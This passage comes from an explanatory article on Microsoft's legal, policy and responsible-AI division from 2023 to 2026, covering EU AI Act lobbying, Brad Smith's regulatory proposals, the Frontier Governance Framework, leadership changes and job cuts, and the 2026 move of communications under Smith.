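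The part of the Act that Microsoft had argued against had a clearer result. When Microsoft released its image generator MAI-Image-1 in the EU, it published a summary of the training data and a model card under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A model card explains what a model can do and where it fails. Policy, legal and engineering staff periodically review such documents together. This changed the paperwork around the product, but Microsoft does not attribute the model's safety filters to the Act in its account.

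Microsoft continued lobbying throughout. Crampton counted more than 60 further sets of rules and guidance that would determine how the Act would apply in practice. The company was helping to develop the code of practice, contributing to technical standards and talking to the EU's AI Office.

On the day of her post, Microsoft also asked the EU to clarify how far developers must go to stop their customers from breaking the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). Crampton raised the related question of when customers who substantially retrain a model take on a developer's duties themselves. The answers matter a great deal to Microsoft because it sells AI tools to companies that build their own systems with them.

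### Smith's proposals and the frontier framework

Smith argued publicly for AI laws. On 12 September 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should require licences for advanced AI models and for high-risk uses, and create an independent agency to oversee them. He also wanted "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, so that people could always slow it down or turn it off. He praised a similar plan by the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

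Microsoft was asking for much more regulation than the United States had. Complying would also have been easier for Microsoft than for a small competitor, because Microsoft already had an office whose staff assessed AI systems and wrote up the results. That advantage doesn't make the proposals insincere or wrong, but it gives legislators a reason to ask smaller companies about them too.

Crampton has been part of this public campaign. She and Smith published a piece on the global governance of AI in September 2024, according to Microsoft's policy blog. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper for the United Kingdom, includes an interview with her about responsible AI. Her office has its own public policy team, and in October 2025 the company advertised a job on that team under government affairs (Microsoft's *Senior Strategist of Public Policy, Office of Responsible AI* (2025)).

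Microsoft has a separate policy for the most capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in February 2025. The framework covers abilities that someone could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft updated it in early 2026, partly to match new regulation, and explained how it tracks the risks of harmful manipulation and of losing control of an AI system. Microsoft says the update did not change how the company operates.

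CELA is most clearly involved in the framework through the Standard, whose rules for frontier models contain the same requirements. Engineering teams do the daily work. According to Microsoft's *Technical Program Manager*, staff in the company's superintelligence team identify the risks of new models, ensure that safeguards are in place before release, and work with Crampton's office and CELA on governance.

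In November 2026 Microsoft also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with nine other companies and six countries. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. CELA handles negotiations with governments, so it was probably involved, though it would need the engineers' help to keep the promise about testing.

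### One office with both jobs

One objection to this arrangement is that the people who check Microsoft's AI systems work alongside the people who lobby on AI law, often in the same office. They have a reason to recommend laws that resemble what Microsoft already does. A reviewer might also hesitate to record a serious problem if doing so would help the case for a stricter law that her colleagues oppose.

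The lawyers are in an especially awkward position because their client is the company, so they can warn it that a product is dangerous but usually can't warn the public. The lawyer Microsoft advertised for in February 2025 would give legal advice to particular groups in the company, help it meet the Standard, and work with policy staff "to support Microsoft's objectives". Mike Jackson leads both AI governance and the AI lawyers, and by August 2026 he was also interim head of digital safety, according to *Mike Jackson*, his Family Online Safety Institute biography.

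Microsoft still has good reasons to keep AI review and policy work together. People who have reviewed hundreds of AI systems can tell colleagues who talk to regulators which legal requirements would work, and learn from them which requirements are coming. Preparing for the EU AI Act would have been harder if the two groups had been in different divisions. Splitting them also wouldn't make the reviewers independent, because they would still work for Microsoft. Scott, who leads the council with Smith, is responsible for AI technology and has his own reasons to want products released.

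Outside testing is a better answer to the objection. Microsoft has worked with ten firms that test for general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. It has also signed agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. But these arrangements are voluntary, and they mostly concern how Microsoft's models behave. They don't cover whether Crampton's office was too lenient with a particular customer's project.

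Critics of Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI often cite the closure of its Ethics and Society team, which the newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023. The team worked with product designers to put the company's AI principles into practice. It had about 30 people in 2020 and around seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the remaining members during a round of 10,000 job cuts. In a recording obtained by Platformer of a meeting about the 2022 reorganization, an AI executive told the team that Nadella and Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

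Microsoft replied that it remained committed to responsible AI and had spent six years adding people to the work in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In May, Crampton announced that the company would hire more. She said nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

Ethics and Society was outside CELA, so its closure is weak evidence about whether lobbying affects Crampton's reviewers. It is stronger evidence that pressure to release products quickly could override ethics work inside engineering. The closure also left Microsoft with fewer specialists who could influence a product during its design. The champions in the product groups are now responsible for more of that work.

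## New leaders, job cuts and the move of communications, 2023 to 2026

Under the 2021 plan, Smith remained chief legal officer, with two general counsels below him. In September 2023 one of the two, Hossein Nowbar, replaced Smith as chief legal officer, and Jonathan Palmer, the head of litigation, became general counsel. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Names Nowbar as Legal Chief, Palmer as General Counsel* (2023) reported the promotions on 13 September from an internal memo by Smith. Nowbar already had his new title on 7 September, when he and Smith signed a post on Microsoft's policy blog announcing that the company would defend customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot AI assistants.

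Microsoft was then close to completing its largest acquisition, the $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Palmer had run litigation since 2022, so he was presumably responsible for the court fight over the deal. He handed litigation to Cindy Randall, another Microsoft lawyer.

### What Smith gave up

Smith continued to lead the division after Nowbar took charge of its lawyers in 2023, and he remained responsible for the lobbyists, the philanthropy staff and the people who reviewed AI systems. His deputies had already taken over more of the daily legal work in 2015 so that he could spend time on public issues. The 2023 change went further, leaving him without a legal title.

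Smith, the company's president, continued to work on legal matters and to speak for Microsoft about its most important case. On 21 September, eight days after the news of Nowbar's promotion, he published a post about the business groups and unions supporting Microsoft against the Federal Trade Commission, which was still appealing to stop the Activision deal.

Microsoft's chief legal officer works in a division run by Smith, and the arrangement makes the job narrower than the title suggests. If the lawyers thought a public promise or a lobbying position was too risky and the policy staff disagreed, Smith would be the lowest-ranking executive with authority over both. He has been a lawyer for most of his career, so he is unlikely to ignore legal advice, but he also has to protect the company's reputation and its relations with governments.

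### More changes among the lawyers

In March 2025 Microsoft promoted Curtis "C.J." Mahoney to general counsel for products and services. He had joined in 2021 from the law firm Williams & Connolly. Palmer remained a general counsel, so Microsoft again had two. Mahoney's job resembled the one Smith gave Lisa Tanzi in 2021, when she took over the lawyers who supported engineering and sales.

Nowbar left in September 2025 after nearly three decades at Microsoft and two years as chief legal officer. Palmer succeeded him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* (2025). Nowbar said he wasn't retiring from the law but wasn't ready to announce his next job. Microsoft declined to discuss the change, so its reasons are unknown.

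Palmer had been at Microsoft since 2010. Before that he had worked at two law firms, including Heller Ehrman, where he managed the Asian offices. Like Nowbar, he got the top legal job after years inside the department. Other senior lawyers had left for better jobs, which had already worried Smith in 2021. David Howard, Palmer's predecessor in litigation, went to Disney, where Horacio Gutierrez, Microsoft's general counsel in 2015, was now the top lawyer.

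In early 2025 Rima Alaily, who had led the competition law group since 2018, became head of a team called Infrastructure Legal Affairs. She explained that Microsoft was "increasingly an infrastructure company" and would spend about $80 billion that fiscal year on data centres for AI, as GeekWire reported. In his 2021 memo, Smith had organized the lawyers around products, customers and the company's own affairs. Data centres bring other legal problems, such as land, electricity and planning permission, and Microsoft was now spending enough on them to justify assigning a senior lawyer to that work.

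### Responsible AI returns to Hutson

Microsoft also created the Trusted Technology Group in early 2025 by combining three parts of CELA: the Privacy, Safety and Regulatory Affairs Group, the Office of Responsible AI, and the Technology for Fundamental Rights Group. Teresa Hutson, who led the new group, wrote on LinkedIn that Microsoft had merged two of the four "pillars" of its mission, earning trust and protecting fundamental rights, and that the reorganization reflected this.

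The merger partly reversed Smith's 2021 decision to move responsible AI from Hutson's team to Julie Brill's. Four years later Hutson got it back, along with most of Brill's regulatory work. This suggests that the boundary between the two teams had stopped being useful, since work on children's safety or on AI that affects human rights could have belonged to either. It doesn't mean that Microsoft had gone back to treating responsible AI as a social cause, because by then the EU AI Act was in force and the office was busy with compliance.

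Brill retired in 2025, and Cari Benn, a former associate general counsel, succeeded her as chief privacy officer. Benn's job was probably smaller than Brill's had been in 2021, since Hutson now ran the wider group.

Hutson led the group for about a year. In February 2026 Jenny Lay-Flurrie took over after a decade as Microsoft's chief accessibility officer, according to GeekWire. Her predecessors had legal backgrounds. Brill was a former regulator, and Hutson had a law degree and had worked on employment and immigration law. Lay-Flurrie's background in accessibility is closer to product design, which may help in a group that depends on engineers to carry out its rules.

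Neil Barnett succeeded her as chief accessibility officer. He had built up the Disability Answer Desk, a support service that has helped more than two million customers. GeekWire reported that Trusted Technology's work by then also included "enterprise resilience".

According to GeekWire, Mike Jackson became the group's chief digital safety officer around June and was responsible for children's safety and some international regulatory work. His biography still called him the interim head of digital safety in August, but it was probably out of date.

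*Tech Moves* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that in September Microsoft promoted Lay-Flurrie to corporate vice president of Trusted Technology. She had already been running the group for seven months.

### Global policy and American politics

In 2025 Lisa Monaco joined Microsoft to lead its global policy work. She had been a partner at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers and then, under President Biden, deputy attorney general, the second most senior post in the US Justice Department. In her new role she could coordinate the government affairs teams that Smith had kept under his direct control in 2021, though it isn't clear whether they report to her.

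Her experience is useful to a company that deals with warrants, cyberattacks and antitrust cases. But she arrived in 2025, when Donald Trump had returned to the presidency and the division's choices were attracting political attention. That year, Microsoft stopped using the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett in an Activision lawsuit soon after the firm had agreed to provide legal services under a deal with the Trump administration. Bloomberg Government noted the timing but did not establish that the deal was the reason. In August, Florida's attorney general named Microsoft in a memo about diversity policies that his office considered illegal. The criticism concerned CELA's own purchasing, because Microsoft had been pressing its outside law firms to become more diverse.

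### What became of the philanthropy team

Justin Spelhaug, who had previously described the nonprofit sales business to outsiders, signed a post on Microsoft's policy blog in October 2026 as president of Microsoft Elevate. The post was about working with the Public Library Association and community programmes to teach people to use AI.

Elevate is probably the successor to all or a large part of Microsoft Philanthropies. Its president, Spelhaug, came from the philanthropy team, which was already running digital skills training in 2021. Spelhaug's title is more senior than that of Mary Snapp, who was a corporate vice president when she took over the company's giving in 2015.

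### How many people work in CELA

Smith's official biographies have put his staff at about 1,300, then 1,400, then 1,500 and most recently about 2,000. GeekWire's figure of 1,600 for June 2021 falls between the last two. Smith planned to add 20% over the following year, which would have brought the total to about 1,920, so he seems to have made most of the hires he planned.

The headcount totals are round numbers that combine lawyers with lobbyists, charity staff and everyone else in the division, so they support few other conclusions. Legal affairs alone had about 800 people in 2016, probably more than half of CELA at the time. The later totals cover the whole division, so comparing them with that figure doesn't show that the legal staff more than doubled. A total can also change when Microsoft moves a team between divisions, as it did with the Trustworthy Computing policy staff in 2014.

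The cuts of 2025 are just as hard to measure. Microsoft cut more than 15,000 jobs that year, mostly in two large rounds. Public filings show that at least 30 of them were attorney jobs in Washington state, where the company has its headquarters. Thirty jobs is less than 2% of a division of 2,000, but it would be nearly 5% of the division's lawyers if attorneys still make up about a third of the staff, as they did in 2001. The count of 30 leaves out lawyers in other states and countries, and CELA staff who aren't lawyers.

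Bloomberg Government mentioned reports that AI agents contributed to some of Microsoft's job cuts. Those reports covered the whole company, so they don't establish that software replaced any of its lawyers. In April 2026 Microsoft made its first buyout offer to employees, aimed at those who had been there longest. CELA has many long-serving employees, but it isn't known how many of them accepted.

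### Communications moves to Smith

On 11 September 2026 Frank Shaw, the chief communications officer, told his staff that he would leave at the end of the year. He had held the post for 17 years, after 12 years at a public relations agency where he worked closely with Microsoft. His department handled the company's events, journalists' access to senior executives and much of its public messaging, recently about AI, the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Xbox business's troubles. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft communications boss Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years*, reported that Shaw had been discussing his departure for some time with his boss, Takeshi Numoto, the chief marketing officer.

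On 24 September, less than two weeks later, Nadella moved communications from marketing to Smith. According to *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026), Nadella wanted a fundamentally new approach in which employees would play a bigger part in telling the company's story. He called this building "in public", a start-up term for showing people a product before it is finished.

Nadella's reason explains why he wanted communications to change, but not why he chose Smith to oversee it. A more obvious reason for that choice is that Smith was already doing much of the job. Sina Finance's *微软CEO安排Brad Smith负责通讯部门* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the change, noted that he had long been Microsoft's public voice on regulation, geopolitics and AI governance. The day before, he had published a post about the company's investments in the Middle East. Numoto's expertise was in selling products, but many of the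 hardest questions reporters were asking Microsoft were about other things.

The move also ended an awkward division of labour. Since Smith set up his own Public Affairs team in 2021, two Microsoft teams, one in marketing and one in CELA, had talked to the press, sometimes about the same events. If a government investigated a Microsoft product, for example, CELA would answer the government and Shaw's staff would answer most of the reporters.

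Building in public may conflict with a legal department's advice. Lawyers usually want employees to be careful about discussing unfinished work, because a regulator or an opponent in court can quote what they say. Smith now has to encourage employees to talk, and he is also responsible for the lawyers who would rather they didn't. He could settle such disagreements faster than two separate divisions would, but that is an improvement only if he gives both sides a fair hearing.

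When one of Microsoft's AI systems causes harm, Smith is now responsible for the office that reviewed it, the lawyers who defend it, the staff who deal with regulators and the people who explain it to the public. This should make the public account better informed, but it also makes it less likely that someone in communications will hear about a disagreement inside CELA and, as an outsider, press for an answer.

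The arrangement is uncommon among large technology companies. *Big Tech Communications* (2026), a comparison of 12 companies by the public relations trade site Everything-PR, found that five communications heads had a stated reporting line to the chief executive and two reported through a president. Microsoft's is presumably one of the two.

### The division at the end of 2026

Shaw, who had run communications since 2009, was still preparing to leave when Bishop (2026) interviewed him in October for *Exit interview*, so his last months overlapped with Smith's first months in charge of communications. The table lists the leaders of CELA's main areas, with the date of a source that names each of them. It includes Elevate on the assumption that it stayed in the division.

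| Area | Leader | Date of source |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work | Jonathan Palmer | September 2025 |
| Global policy | Lisa Monaco | September 2025 |
| Privacy | Cari Benn | September 2025 |
| Trusted Technology | Jenny Lay-Flurrie | September 2026 |
| Responsible AI | Natasha Crampton | September 2026 |
| Digital safety | Mike Jackson | Mid-2026 |
| Accessibility | Neil Barnett | First half of 2026 |
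| Elections and democracy (Tech for Society) | Ginny Badanes | September 2026 |
| Digital Crimes Unit | Steven Masada | September 2026 |
| Microsoft Elevate | Justin Spelhaug | October 2026 |
| Communications | Frank Shaw, until the end of the year | October 2026 |

None of the 12 team leaders in Smith's 2021 plan appears in the table, though some may still run teams that the table leaves out, such as US government affairs.
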